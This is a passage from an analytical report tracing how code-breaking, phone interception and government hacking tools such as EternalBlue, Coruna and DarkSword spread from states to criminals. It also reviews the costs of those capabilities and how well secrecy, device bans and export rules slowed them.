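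Suitable data was scarcer. Maurya and colleagues count about 2,000 samples in the 2004 keyboard study, about 10,000 in the 2005 study, 900 in the 2023 study and a little over 10,000 in their own. Datasets had hardly grown in two decades, and the 2026 advance depended on the variety of its data. Maurya writes in his thesis that a lack of realistic, diverse data held the field back more than a lack of modelling ideas. He was promoting a new dataset, but his claim is supported by how badly otherwise good models performed on new keyboards. Ayati and colleagues also report a shortage of large public datasets.

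This shortage protects some victims better than others. Harrison and colleagues point out that every laptop of a given model has the same keyboard, so recording a few hundred key presses on one popular laptop might be enough to attack many people. They tested only one laptop, so they don't know how well a system trained on one laptop would work even on an identical one.

Publication eased the shortages of data and expertise, and it seems to have determined how quickly further work followed. Ayati and colleagues could work without recording any typing because the 2023 team had put its data online. Fernández and colleagues released their software, their simulator and all of their roughly 3,500 examples. Tuch and Ostertág presented their one-click version 14 months after *Deep-TEMPEST* appeared. The comparable step after van Eck's demonstration took nearly 29 years, although in 2024 most of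 the necessary software already existed. Maurya and colleagues, by contrast, published part of their dataset and offer the rest only to academic researchers who ask for it.

Trained models have replaced the analyst mainly in the last stage, which is turning a recording into text. Specialists still had to derive the equations, design the antenna and label thousands of recordings with the right answers, but they need to do this only once if they publish the results. Someone who downloads a finished model can use it without that knowledge, as long as the target resembles the training examples and a microphone or antenna can get close enough. Someone with some skill has to collect new examples and retrain the model for a different kind of screen or keyboard.

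## How did code-breaking and phone interception become affordable?

An eavesdropper has to stay near a screen to read it from its stray radio signals, but a code-breaker can record an encrypted message and work on it anywhere, for as long as necessary. If the cipher has no useful flaw, the code-breaker has to try keys, so the price of computing should matter more here than it did for reading screens. The US Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a good test because cryptographers began publishing the cost of breaking it before it became official. Intercepting mobile phone calls became cheap in a different way, although the problem looks similar.

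### Seventy-two quadrillion keys

IBM designed the DES cipher, and the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) issued it as a federal standard on 23 November 1977, according to NIST's history *Data Encryption Standard*. A DES key is a string of 56 binary digits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, which the chip company Rambus writes out as 72,057,594,037,927,936.

To search for a key, the attacker needs a short piece of an enciphered message and its original text. Eight characters are usually enough, and many files begin with a standard header that the attacker can guess. A machine enciphers the known text under one key after another until the result matches the enciphered piece. On average, it finds the key after trying half the possibilities, or about 36 quadrillion keys.

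The chips in such a machine don't need to exchange results, so an attacker who buys twice as many finishes in half the time. Cryptographers found subtler attacks in the early 1990s, but these required about 140 trillion known pieces of text. Wiener (1993), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, concluded that trying every key was still the most practical method.

### Twenty million dollars or seventy-two million

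Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford University, suspected that the key was too short when he saw the proposed Data Encryption Standard (DES) in March 1975. Diffie (1998) recalls in *Foreword to Cracking DES* that he first estimated a $650 million machine would take a week to find a key. By the time he and his colleague Martin Hellman published their paper in 1977, they had reduced the estimate to $20 million and a day. Most of that improvement came from a better design, since chips had not become hundreds of times cheaper in two years.

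The standards bureau put the question to a workshop of 20 outside specialists in August 1976. Meissner (1976) records both sides in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*. Diffie said that the $20 million machine would find a key in 10 hours on average, at about $5,000 per key, and that the price per key might fall to $50 within ten years. Critics replied that his $10 chip would need 40 microseconds to test a key, not the one microsecond his plan allowed. A chip manufacturer's representative thought the chips would cost nearer $100 each in an order of a million.

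The workshop's own version of a million-chip machine would have been about as fast but would have cost $72 million. The specialists gave it a 10–20% chance of success and did not expect it to be running before 1990.

Diffie also raised the less-noticed possibility that somebody might build a powerful parallel computer for a legitimate purpose and somebody else might then use it to break codes. He thought this unlikely within 10 years but a real concern within 25.

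### From paper designs to working machines

Michael Wiener, an engineer at the Canadian laboratory Bell-Northern Research, published a much more detailed design in 1993. He specified the chip down to its individual logic gates and chose an established manufacturing process so he didn't have to guess about future technology. A $1 million machine would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. Three people could develop it in about ten months for another $500,000. Wiener never intended to build it, but he concluded that large governments were no longer the only ones able to attack DES.

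The first public success at finding a DES key came from volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet, without any special machine. In June 1997 they won a prize that RSA Data Security had offered that January. According to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, up to 14,000 machines took part on a single day. A second volunteer group won another contest in early 1998 after 39 days. Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search An Update* (1997) pointed out that 21 of his updated chips could match the entire first effort. Diffie objected that a spy could hardly ask thousands of strangers for help.

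In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, won the next contest with its own machine, which it said had taken less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. The machine found the key in 56 hours. Clayton notes that it had searched only 24.8% of the possible keys by then, so the usual figure of 56 hours is partly luck. The average search would have taken about four and a half days.

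This was the first machine built specifically to break DES that anyone had acknowledged running. Clayton adds that people assumed major governments had owned such machines for years, but no public source gives a date for the first one, so the lag between state use and public demonstration is unknown.

Designing a custom chip was still too expensive for most people. In 2006, researchers at the German universities of Bochum and Kiel avoided that cost by building a machine from 120 FPGAs, which are mass-produced chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA*, by Kumar, Paar and colleagues, reports that the machine cost less than $10,000 and that its searches took 8.7 days on average.

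### How fast did the price fall?

Because money and time are interchangeable, these designs can be compared in dollar-days, which are a machine's cost multiplied by its average search time in days. A machine that costs $10,000 and takes 8.7 days comes to 87,000 dollar-days, and lower is better. Dividing this figure by the number of days the machine lasts gives the hardware cost of finding each key. If COPACOBANA runs for three years, each key costs about $80, plus electricity.

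| Year | Design | Cost | Average search | Dollar-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman, on paper | $20 million | 10 hours | 8.3 million |
| 1993 | Wiener, on paper | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 146,000 |
| 1997 | Wiener's update, on paper | $1 million | 35 minutes | 24,000 |
| 1998 | EFF, built | $250,000 | 4.5 days | 1.1 million |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA, built | $10,000 | 8.7 days | 87,000 |

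The price fell by a factor of 96 in the 29 years between the first row and the last. That is about 15% a year, or a halving every 4.4 years, which is surprisingly slow for computing. The price also rose partway through the list, because the EFF's real machine scored 46 times worse than the design Wiener had published the year before.

It's better to compare built machines and paper designs separately. Between the two built machines, the price fell by a factor of 13 in eight years, from 1.1 million to 87,000 dollar-days. That is a fall of roughly 27% a year, or a halving every 2.2 years, which is close to the two-year halving that Pilz and colleagues give for AI chips. Between the paper designs of 1977 and 1993, the price fell by about 22% a year.

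The paper designs look much cheaper partly because they leave out some costs. Wiener's $1 million excludes the $500,000 for development, and his chip price of $10.50 assumes an order of at least 10,000. The EFF ordered about 1,500 chips and made one machine. In 1997 Wiener wrote that the smaller versions of his design made little sense unless somebody built several for different customers. Paper designs also don't incur the expense of a faulty batch of chips.

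Even the two machines that were built are not perfectly comparable. COPACOBANA's price covers materials and manufacturing but not the researchers' time, and the manufacturer Xilinx donated their chips. The 8.7 days is calculated from the machine's speed. The true rate of decline may therefore have been somewhat lower than 27%. Adjusting for inflation, which none of these figures do, would raise the rate a little.

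### How predictable was it?

At least two cost predictions from the previous two decades were too optimistic, although *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, December 1998) said the predictions had "turned out to be dead-on". In 1981 Robert Jueneman, who worked for a satellite company, predicted that by 1985 $500,000 would buy a machine that found a key every hour. That is about 21,000 dollar-days per key, which even Wiener's paper designs had not quite reached by 1997. Diffie's forecast of a $50 key was also too optimistic. If Wiener's 1993 machine lasted about 40,000 hours, as Diffie's figures imply for his own, each key would still have cost about $88 seventeen years after the forecast.

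The paper designs did not improve steadily either. A 1984 design in Clayton's survey comes to 14 million dollar-days, and one from 1992 comes to 8 million, hardly better than Diffie and Hellman's. Wiener's design, a year later, was 55 times better than the 1992 one. He attributed most of this improvement to a cheaper chip and to pipelining, which works like an assembly line. His chip had 16 encryptions in progress at once and finished one every clock tick. The 22% annual decline between 1977 and 1993 is therefore an average over a long period of little progress and one large improvement at the end.

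The cautious specialists of 1976 were fairly accurate by comparison. Their $72 million machine for 1990 works out to about 30 million dollar-days. If that figure had halved every two years, it would have reached 1.9 million by 1998, less than twice what the EFF achieved. If they made a mistake, it was to find the answer reassuring, because a standard may last for decades and an eavesdropper can keep recorded messages until breaking them becomes affordable. Diffie warned in 1998 that everything people had ever enciphered with DES was now vulnerable if somebody had stored it.

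Nobody could have named the year in which a private group would break DES, but it was always clear that one eventually would. A forecaster who assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper would have predicted the date to within a decade or so. That was accurate enough for governments and companies to plan replacements for the cipher, though many were slow to adopt them.

### From a machine to a service

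John Gilmore, who led the EFF project, suggested in a 1998 press release from the publisher O'Reilly that a teenager might build such a machine in five years. No public example had appeared by 2003, and the cheap machine that arrived in 2006 came from two university departments.

By then there were other ways to get the computing power. IETF's *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, a 2006 warning from the body that sets internet standards, lists botnets alongside cheap FPGAs. A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal has secretly taken over. The criminal could use it to repeat what the volunteers did in 1997, without buying hardware or asking permission.

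DES cracking was first packaged as a service that customers could use without owning a machine or knowing anything about chips. In 2012, 14 years after the EFF's machine, *Breaking Microsoft's PPTP Protocol* (Schneier, 2012) described a commercial website that would find a DES key in under a day. *FPGA password cracking supercomputer*, a mailing-list post from the same year, gives the price as around $200. This was the full retail price, so it included any profit the owners made.

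Diffie's worry about a legitimate machine also came true, though it took longer than 25 years. Graphics cards are parallel computers sold for playing games. A popular free password-cracking program added support for cracking DES keys in August 2016, and *Key lengths revisited* (Tezcan, 2022) found that one gaming card could test 3.87 billion keys a second. At that speed, the card would take 215 days to try every key and would find the right one in about 108 days on average. At its launch price of $499, the average search comes to about 54,000 dollar-days.

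This is only about 40% less than COPACOBANA 16 years earlier, in 2006. The comparison understates progress in chips, because COPACOBANA's circuits only tested keys, while the card is a general-purpose product. But the buyer of the card doesn't have to assemble 120 chips or know how to configure them. After 2006, access to DES-breaking widened mainly because it required less skill, while the price per key changed much less.

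An attacker can also avoid most of the search if somebody else has already done it. Hellman had worked out by 1980 that if the same known text appears in every message, one very large computation can produce tables that shorten all later searches. In January 2026, Google's security company Mandiant published such tables for an obsolete Windows login system based on DES. Losby (2026) reports in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* that the tables let people recover keys in under 12 hours on consumer hardware costing less than $600.

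That is about 300 dollar-days, or 180 times better than the gaming card, but only because Google's computers had already done the heavy computation once for everybody. Mandiant wanted to persuade organisations to switch the old system off, because its consultants kept finding it in use more than two decades after cryptographers had shown its weakness. The tables don't help with DES messages in general, but where they do apply, the price of the full search is no longer a good guide to who can break the cipher.

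### A phone cipher with a shorter key

GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile phone standard, came into service in Europe in 1991. Most networks encrypted calls between the phone and the mast with the A5/1 cipher. Its key was nominally 64 bits long, but early networks commonly set ten of those bits to zero. The remaining 54 bits allow a quarter as many keys as DES. If the price of computing had been the only barrier, a private group could have broken A5/1 at about the time the EFF broke DES, but it took more than a decade longer.

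One reason was that the designers had kept A5/1 secret, whereas the US government published DES in full. An outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 the programmer Marc Briceno reconstructed the complete design from a handset. Within a year, Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described an attack that would find a key on a single PC in seconds or minutes, after a large one-time computation.

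However, they had no practical way to capture a call. A GSM call jumps between radio frequencies several hundred times a second, in a pattern set by the network. Recording one required a suitable receiver and detailed knowledge of the signalling between phone and mast. Both were found mainly in the companies that made network equipment and the agencies that bought interception systems from them.

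The large computation came first. In February 2008 David Hulton, who later built the machine behind the $200 DES service, and a colleague announced that they were preparing tables for A5/1, but they never released them. The German cryptographer Karsten Nohl then organised volunteers to compute a set on ordinary graphics cards. In December 2009 he announced at a Berlin hacker conference that the tables were ready. They took up about two terabytes and fitted on a few hard disks costing a few hundred dollars. The GSM Association, the industry's trade body, replied that an attacker would still need a complex radio receiver.

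This answer was reasonable for about a year. In December 2010, Nohl and the programmer Sylvain Munaut showed that they could intercept a call and a text message on a live network. Their receivers were Motorola handsets that cost about $15 each and ran new software from volunteers at Osmocom, the project that later announced the $20 television stick. The volunteers had worked out how to make an old phone output everything it received.

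Governments could already do this. According to an NSA document that Edward Snowden leaked and the Washington Post published in December 2013, the agency could process A5/1 traffic without the key. The document doesn't show when the agency gained this ability, so the lag between state and individual use is again unknown.

KASUMI, a newer cipher used on the same networks, is approaching the point A5/1 had reached. Tezcan and Leander (2025), in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, calculate that about 11 top-end gaming cards could break its GSM version in a year. Their program ran more than 15 times faster than one published by other researchers in 2024. If costs fell 27% a year, as they did for the DES machines, hardware alone would have taken more than eight years to give the same improvement.

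### Pretending to be the network

An easier way to intercept 2G calls required no code-breaking. On a 2G network, only the phone has to authenticate itself, and the mast decides whether calls are encrypted. A device that imitates a mast and transmits a strong enough signal can therefore attract nearby phones, collect their identity numbers and turn off encryption for their calls. This device is called an IMSI catcher, after the international mobile subscriber identity, the number on the SIM card.

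The German company Rohde & Schwarz presented an IMSI catcher to the authorities in 1996, and by 1997 it had a version that could also listen to outgoing calls. Police forces became the main known customers. The best-known American model, the StingRay, cost about $68,000, and its successor about $135,000, according to price lists that journalists later obtained from public records.

On 31 July 2010, the security researcher Kristin Paget, then known as Chris Paget, demonstrated a home-made phone interceptor at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. It cost about $1,500, most of it for the laptop, which was about one forty-fifth of the StingRay's price. Phones in the room connected to the device, which carried their outgoing calls without encryption and recorded them. It worked only on 2G phones and could not receive incoming calls. The demonstration came 14 years after Rohde & Schwarz's first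 model.

Little of that fall came from cheaper computing. An ordinary laptop could easily have handled a few calls years earlier. Paget depended on a software-defined radio, which replaced the specialised transmitter, and on free software that volunteers had written from the published GSM specifications. Police IMSI catchers had been expensive mainly because of the engineering, but also because they were sold to a small market of government buyers.

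### What the criminals wanted

Criminals took up fake masts within a few years, but used them to send text messages. These messages avoid the operator's spam filters because they never pass through its network, and the sender can make them appear to come from a bank. In China, manufacturers sold ready-made sets that fitted in a car, and spammers and fraudsters drove them through crowded districts. By March 2014 the Chinese authorities had announced more than 1,500 arrests in a campaign against the trade.

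The same fraud reached Britain later. In June 2024 the City of London Police announced two arrests over a home-made mast that they believed had sent thousands of fraudulent texts, and called the case the first of its kind in the country. A year later, a London court sentenced Ruichen Xiong, a student, to more than a year in prison. He had driven around the city for several days in March 2025 with a fake mast in the boot of his car, sending messages that imitated trusted organisations to try to get people to enter their personal details on a website. Modern phones connect by default to newer networks, which, unlike 2G, prove their identity to the phone, so these devices generally have to force phones back to 2G first.

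| Capability | First state use | Public demonstration | Packaged tool | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a DES key | Unknown | 1997 by volunteers; 1998 by one machine | 2012, paid service | No dated case |
| Breaking A5/1 calls | Unknown | December 2010, on a live network | None easy to use | No dated case |
| Imitating a mast | On sale to authorities from 1996 | July 2010 | 2014 or earlier | 2014 or earlier |

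Criminals were therefore using fake masts at most about 18 years after states first did, and less than four years after Paget's demonstration. The Chinese gangs may have started before 2014, and their suppliers may not have needed Paget's example, since the free software was already public. In Britain the first known case came 14 years after the demonstration, so even a packaged tool can reach some countries much later than others.

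The price of computing alone would have predicted fairly well when DES could be broken, but not when phones could be intercepted. A5/1 had fewer effective keys than DES, yet it lasted longer because its design was secret and its signals were hard to record. Imitating a phone mast took very little computing, so a forecast based on computing prices would have suggested that amateurs could do it long before 2010. Phone interception also depended on cheap radios and free software, which arrived when particular people made them, as the twenty-dollar receiver did.

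Price does not explain the last column either. Recovering a DES key cost $200 in 2012, which a criminal could easily afford, but the key opened only one person's connection, and the buyer still had to find something valuable inside. A fake mast reached thousands of phones in an afternoon. The capability that spread furthest among criminals let them reach many victims without choosing any of them. They had little use for listening to a particular person's calls, which was the capability the police had paid for.

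## How did government hacking tools and spyware reach criminals?

Hacking tools are software and can be copied, whereas each fake phone mast has to be built. Anyone who obtains a copy has the same tool as its maker, without paying to develop it. Criminals have obtained several tools this way that intelligence agencies wrote or bought, and cheaper computing had almost nothing to do with it.

### EternalBlue

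EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for five years, according to Washington Post reporting cited in International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, and a former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Its users also worried about what would happen if it leaked. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes the Post's account of officials discussing whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The NSA told the company only after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit.

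Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online on 14 April (Virus Bulletin, 2018). The ransomware WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment, struck on 12 May, and a more destructive program, NotPetya, followed on 27 June.

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a British government audit. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* reports that the auditors found the attack had affected 81 of England's 236 health service trusts and infected computers at 595 family doctors' practices. Health officials estimated that hospitals had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. Nobody knew how many appointments family doctors had cancelled, or how many ambulances had been diverted from the five emergency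 departments that could not treat some patients. The damage could have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a kill switch on the evening of the attack.

NotPetya cost three victims a combined total of nearly $1 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives estimates of up to $10 billion in damage worldwide. NotPetya also spread in ways that didn't use the NSA's EternalBlue exploit, so EternalBlue did not cause all of this damage.

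Neither attack is a good example of a tool reaching ordinary criminals. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, and the US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, even though the attackers demanded ransoms as a criminal gang would. If they are right, two rival states were using the NSA's exploit within eleven weeks of its publication.

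A less famous attack is better evidence of criminal use. The security company Proofpoint found that somebody had used the same exploit as early as April to hijack computers and mine cryptocurrency on them, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Proofpoint thought this operation might have been larger than WannaCry. If its operators got the exploit from the Shadow Brokers, they were using it within 16 days of its publication.

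The attackers did not need the NSA's skill. Microsoft described WannaCry as regular ransomware to which its makers had added publicly available exploit code. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that the code targeted, but the victims had still not installed the fix 59 days after its release. The attack worked because of this delay between a fix's release and its installation, which is called the patch gap.

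Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Everyone who downloaded EternalBlue, however, could use it repeatedly until the targets updated their computers, whereas a missile can be fired only once.

### Spyware for sale

Few governments can write an exploit as good as EternalBlue, and since the 2000s private companies have sold finished surveillance tools to those that can't. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold software for monitoring computers and phones to police forces and intelligence services. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, which takes over a phone and gives the customer access to its messages, microphone and camera. According to a price list that journalists reported in 2016, NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for spying on ten iPhones, or $115,000 per phone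 in total.

Companies such as Hacking Team sold hacking tools to governments that had money but few skilled hackers. This also meant the tools could leak from more places. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, including exploits for flaws that software makers did not yet know about. Within days, criminals had added one of these exploits to the attack kits they rented to one another.

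The exploits can also pass from one government's supplier to another government. In August 2024 Google reported that hackers it linked to the Russian state had used exploits identical or strikingly similar to ones from the spyware companies NSO and Intellexa. Google did not know how the hackers had obtained them.

### Coruna's three users

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) gives the fullest account of such tools reaching criminals. It describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. In February 2025, Google's researchers caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of the kit against chosen targets. That summer, they found it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors. By the end of the year, a profit-seeking group operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake financial websites and was using it against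 visitors from any country.

The criminals did not have to find any of Coruna's 23 exploits themselves, but they had changed what the kit did after it got into a phone. Their software searched for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, and some of the comments in its code looked as if a language model had written them. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

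The kit's origin is less certain. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, said that Coruna "took millions of dollars to develop" and was very likely an American government tool. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes him. It also quotes a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the US defence contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit.

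Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, admitted stealing from his employer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he took eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. His written contracts with the broker also provided for further payments in return for technical support.

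The connection between Williams and Coruna seems likely but unconfirmed, though Smalley treats it as established. The department's announcement does not name Coruna. Google's researchers say they don't know how the kit passed between its users, but they suspect a market in second-hand exploits. Even if Williams sold Coruna to the broker, somebody else must have got it to the criminals in China.

A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, spread faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it since at least November 2025. Its users included customers of the Turkish company PARS Defense, who targeted people in Turkey and Malaysia, and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reports that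 a version of DarkSword appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub about a week after Google published its account in March 2026.

| Tool | Earliest known use | How it got out | Use by other states | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | About 2012, by the NSA | Theft, then publication | May and June 2017 | April 2017 |
| Coruna | February 2025, by a surveillance company's customer | Probably theft and resale | Summer 2025 | End of 2025 |
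| DarkSword | November 2025, by a group targeting people in Saudi Arabia | Unknown at first, then publication | From November 2025 | 2026 |

The roughly ten months between the first and last dates for Coruna are almost certainly shorter than the time the kit took to reach criminals. That period starts when Google first noticed the kit, but the kit's newest exploits were for iPhone software from December 2023, and Apple began fixing the flaws they used in January 2024. The developers probably had working exploits by then, nearly two years before the criminals did.

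### From chosen targets to anyone

By autumn 2026, criminals were using these kits on a large scale. *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (Sabin, 2026) describes two campaigns by criminal groups with suspected ties to China. One infected the phone of a bank or finance company employee who had only scrolled past a football advertisement on Instagram. The other reached people through nearly 8,000 legitimate websites. The week before, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had revealed that someone had also used advertisements to deliver spyware to people at the news network Al Jazeera, targeting at least 45 devices there.

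In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to another operation, which had targeted people in over 47 countries since May. The operators did not write the kits they used, which came from the Coruna and DarkSword families.

It is harder to say how common such infections are. Smalley reports that iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' phones. About 75% of the company's detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest involved commercial spyware such as Pegasus. If the same split applies to the consumer scans, criminals had infected about 0.8 phones per 1,000. In 2024 iVerify had found Pegasus alone on 2.5 phones per 1,000, but many of the people checking their phones then had reason to suspect somebody was spying on them. So the two rates can't show whether infections have become more common. iVerify also sells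 protection against spyware, and people who choose to scan their phones are not a random sample.

The claim that the attackers have changed is more convincing, because independent researchers at Google and elsewhere have found the same thing. Smalley notes that companies sell Pegasus and similar products only to states. Coruna and DarkSword give criminals similar control over a phone, but only if its owner has not updated it.

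Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had fixed all the flaws Coruna exploited by the time Google saw anyone using the kit. Apple had also fixed the flaws DarkSword exploited before the public leak. But up to a quarter of iPhones were still running the previous major version of Apple's software at the time, according to CyberScoop, so there were many potential victims. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reports that in December 2026 WhatsApp responded to the continuing attacks by saying it would require users of vulnerable iPhones to update.

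### Why new exploits still cost millions

Brokers' advertised prices for new phone exploits have risen, which suggests that hacking phones is not simply getting cheaper. The American broker Zerodium offered up to $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015 and up to $2 million in 2019. In 2023 Operation Zero, the Russian broker to which court documents suggest Williams sold his employer's exploits, raised its top offer for a phone exploit to $20 million. SecurityWeek still described its offers as "tens of millions" in 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, it fell by a factor of 16 between 2015 and 2023, while the highest of these offers rose twentyfold.

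These are advertised prices, which a broker has reason to exaggerate. Operation Zero may also have to pay more because many researchers won't sell to Russia. Williams's sales are better evidence of what sellers receive, and they averaged at most $500,000 per component. But a component may be only part of a working attack, and Williams, as a thief, had little bargaining power, so a complete new exploit could still be expensive.

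Inside Telecom's *Privatized Cyber Espionage Scandal Shakes US Defense* quotes a post in which Operation Zero attributed its increase to high demand. Better defences probably contributed too. Apple has added several layers of protection to its phones, so an attacker generally has to combine several exploits, and a single fix can make the combination useless. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that iPhone exploits are among the most expensive to research, which is why mostly states have had them.

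Most of that expense is for skilled work. A government short of computing power could rent it, but it can't easily hire the few people able to find such flaws, so it buys what they have made, as PARS Defense's customers did. Russia has capable hackers of its own, yet even the suspected Russian group used two kits that other attackers already had, perhaps because buying or copying them was easier than making new ones.

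Copying a tool therefore costs far less than making a new one. Suppose the criminals paid $4 million for Coruna, the most that Williams could have received for everything he sold. Spread over 42,000 phones, that would be about $95 each, less than a thousandth of what NSO charged per target in 2016 for a customer with ten targets. The real figure is unknown. The criminals may have paid much less for the kit, but they also had to pay for websites and advertisements.

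The two prices are also for different things. NSO's customer wants to get into ten particular phones. Their owners may keep them fully updated, so the customer needs new exploits whenever Apple fixes the old ones. The criminals can use an old kit and wait for people who haven't updated. They would have little reason to spend millions on a new exploit, because using it on thousands of phones would soon expose it. Google's researchers caught only parts of Coruna when the surveillance company's customer was using it sparingly, but recovered the whole kit from the criminals' websites.

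## Which controls slowed the spread of earlier techniques?

Governments tried to stop many of these techniques from spreading by classifying research, banning devices, requiring licences for exports and making their own machines harder to attack. Nobody can observe how fast a technique would have spread without a control, so any estimate of the control's effect is an inference. The most useful evidence is how soon people got the technique once the control ended, whether they could already get it from a country without the control, and how hard the control was to evade.

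### Secrecy

Van Eck's paper appeared forty-two years after the Bell Labs demonstration on Varick Street, but classification doesn't explain the whole delay. For much of that time, few people outside government had a computer screen worth reading, and the US Army forgot about the problem for several years. A better measure of classification's effect is how long outsiders needed once they started looking, which was about two years for van Eck's team at a telephone company's laboratory. Their project began in January 1983, and by February 1985 they were reading screens from a van in London. According to Highland, the Dutch post and telephone company was testing electronic mail in people's homes when several users found that they could read a neighbour's messages, so the work didn't begin as an attempt to spy on anybody.

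Secrecy had worked mainly because outside specialists thought the eavesdropping was too hard to try, so businesses left their equipment unprotected. Governments, however, already knew about the risk. In March 1986, a British minister told Parliament that it had been "known and accepted for many years" and that the government had approved a larger protection programme in 1980 and 1981, according to Hansard (1986), the parliamentary record. The government approved that programme about four years before van Eck made the risk public.

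After van Eck published the attack in 1985, secrecy probably hindered defenders more than attackers, because the defences stayed secret. Van Eck noted that makers of equipment on the US government's approved list could not export it or sell it to the public without official permission. Twenty years later, Kuhn found in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* that the test limits were still classified and that requests under freedom-of-information law had produced only excerpts. Only a few defence contractors with security clearances could build to the standard. Other designers had no training in the subject, so they missed cheap precautions they could have taken early in a product's design.

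Canada made the eavesdropping itself a crime. Seline (1990), in *Eavesdropping on the electronic emanations of digital equipment*, argued that the Canadian law hindered countermeasures more than it prevented surveillance. *TEMPEST Paper by Former Civilian (2/2)* (1995), a mailing-list post, explains why. The police cannot detect an eavesdropper who only listens, while a ban on owning the equipment stops researchers from testing defences. This seems right, though without known cases, nobody can show that the law failed either.

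### Bans on listening equipment

US law also bans devices that are "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. That wording covers a purpose-built bug but not a television set or a laptop, the equipment that van Eck and later hobbyists used.

Congress went further with mobile phones. In the early 1990s, most American mobile phones sent calls as unencrypted analogue radio, which people could listen to with a scanner, a receiver that searches frequencies for activity. In 1992 Congress banned the manufacture, import and sale of scanners that could receive these calls or that users could readily alter to do so. Before the ban, more than 22 brands of scanner could receive mobile phone calls, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999).

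The ban was easy to get round. Gregson (1997), in *Congress Finds Everyone Has Their Own Ideas on Eavesdropping*, reports an estimate that people had modified several hundred thousand of the country's 10 to 20 million scanners. One North Carolina dealer sold legal scanners by mail and offered to modify them as a separate service, which he said was within the law. Officials from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Justice Department and the FBI conceded they had done little to enforce the rules. By then a Florida couple had overheard House Speaker Newt Gingrich discussing political strategy with colleagues, one of whom was on a mobile phone.

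Still, the estimate implies that owners had modified only a few per cent of scanners, so the ban may have reduced casual listening. *Much ado about wireless telephone privacy*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Urgent Communications, argued that this achieved little, because casual listeners rarely know the people they overhear and soon get bored. Anyone who wanted to hear a particular person's calls had good reason to buy an altered scanner.

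The switch to digital phones made a bigger difference, delaying cheap interception of American calls by somewhat more than a decade. In 1999 the House committee estimated that interception equipment cost about $200 for analogue calls and $10,000 to $30,000 for digital calls, or 50 to 150 times as much. The committee wanted to stop anyone from developing a cheap digital scanner, and that April the FCC's *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) tightened the existing ban and required a warning label. But when digital interception became cheap in December 2010, the receivers were $15 mobile phones running new software, which a rule about scanners could hardly have prevented.

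### Export rules on encryption

The US government used export rules on encryption to try to slow the spread of a defence, so that its agencies could keep reading other people's messages. The rules matter here because, as computing costs fall, individuals will eventually be able to break any cipher weak enough for an agency to break.

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how, for most of the period, the government classed encryption as a munition and required a separate licence for each sale abroad. A 1992 deal gave faster approval to products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A personal computer could then find such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit DES key takes about 65,000 times as long. The DES machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 could therefore have found a 40-bit key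 in about six seconds on average.

The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where they did not formally apply. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a second, stronger version for customers at home was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

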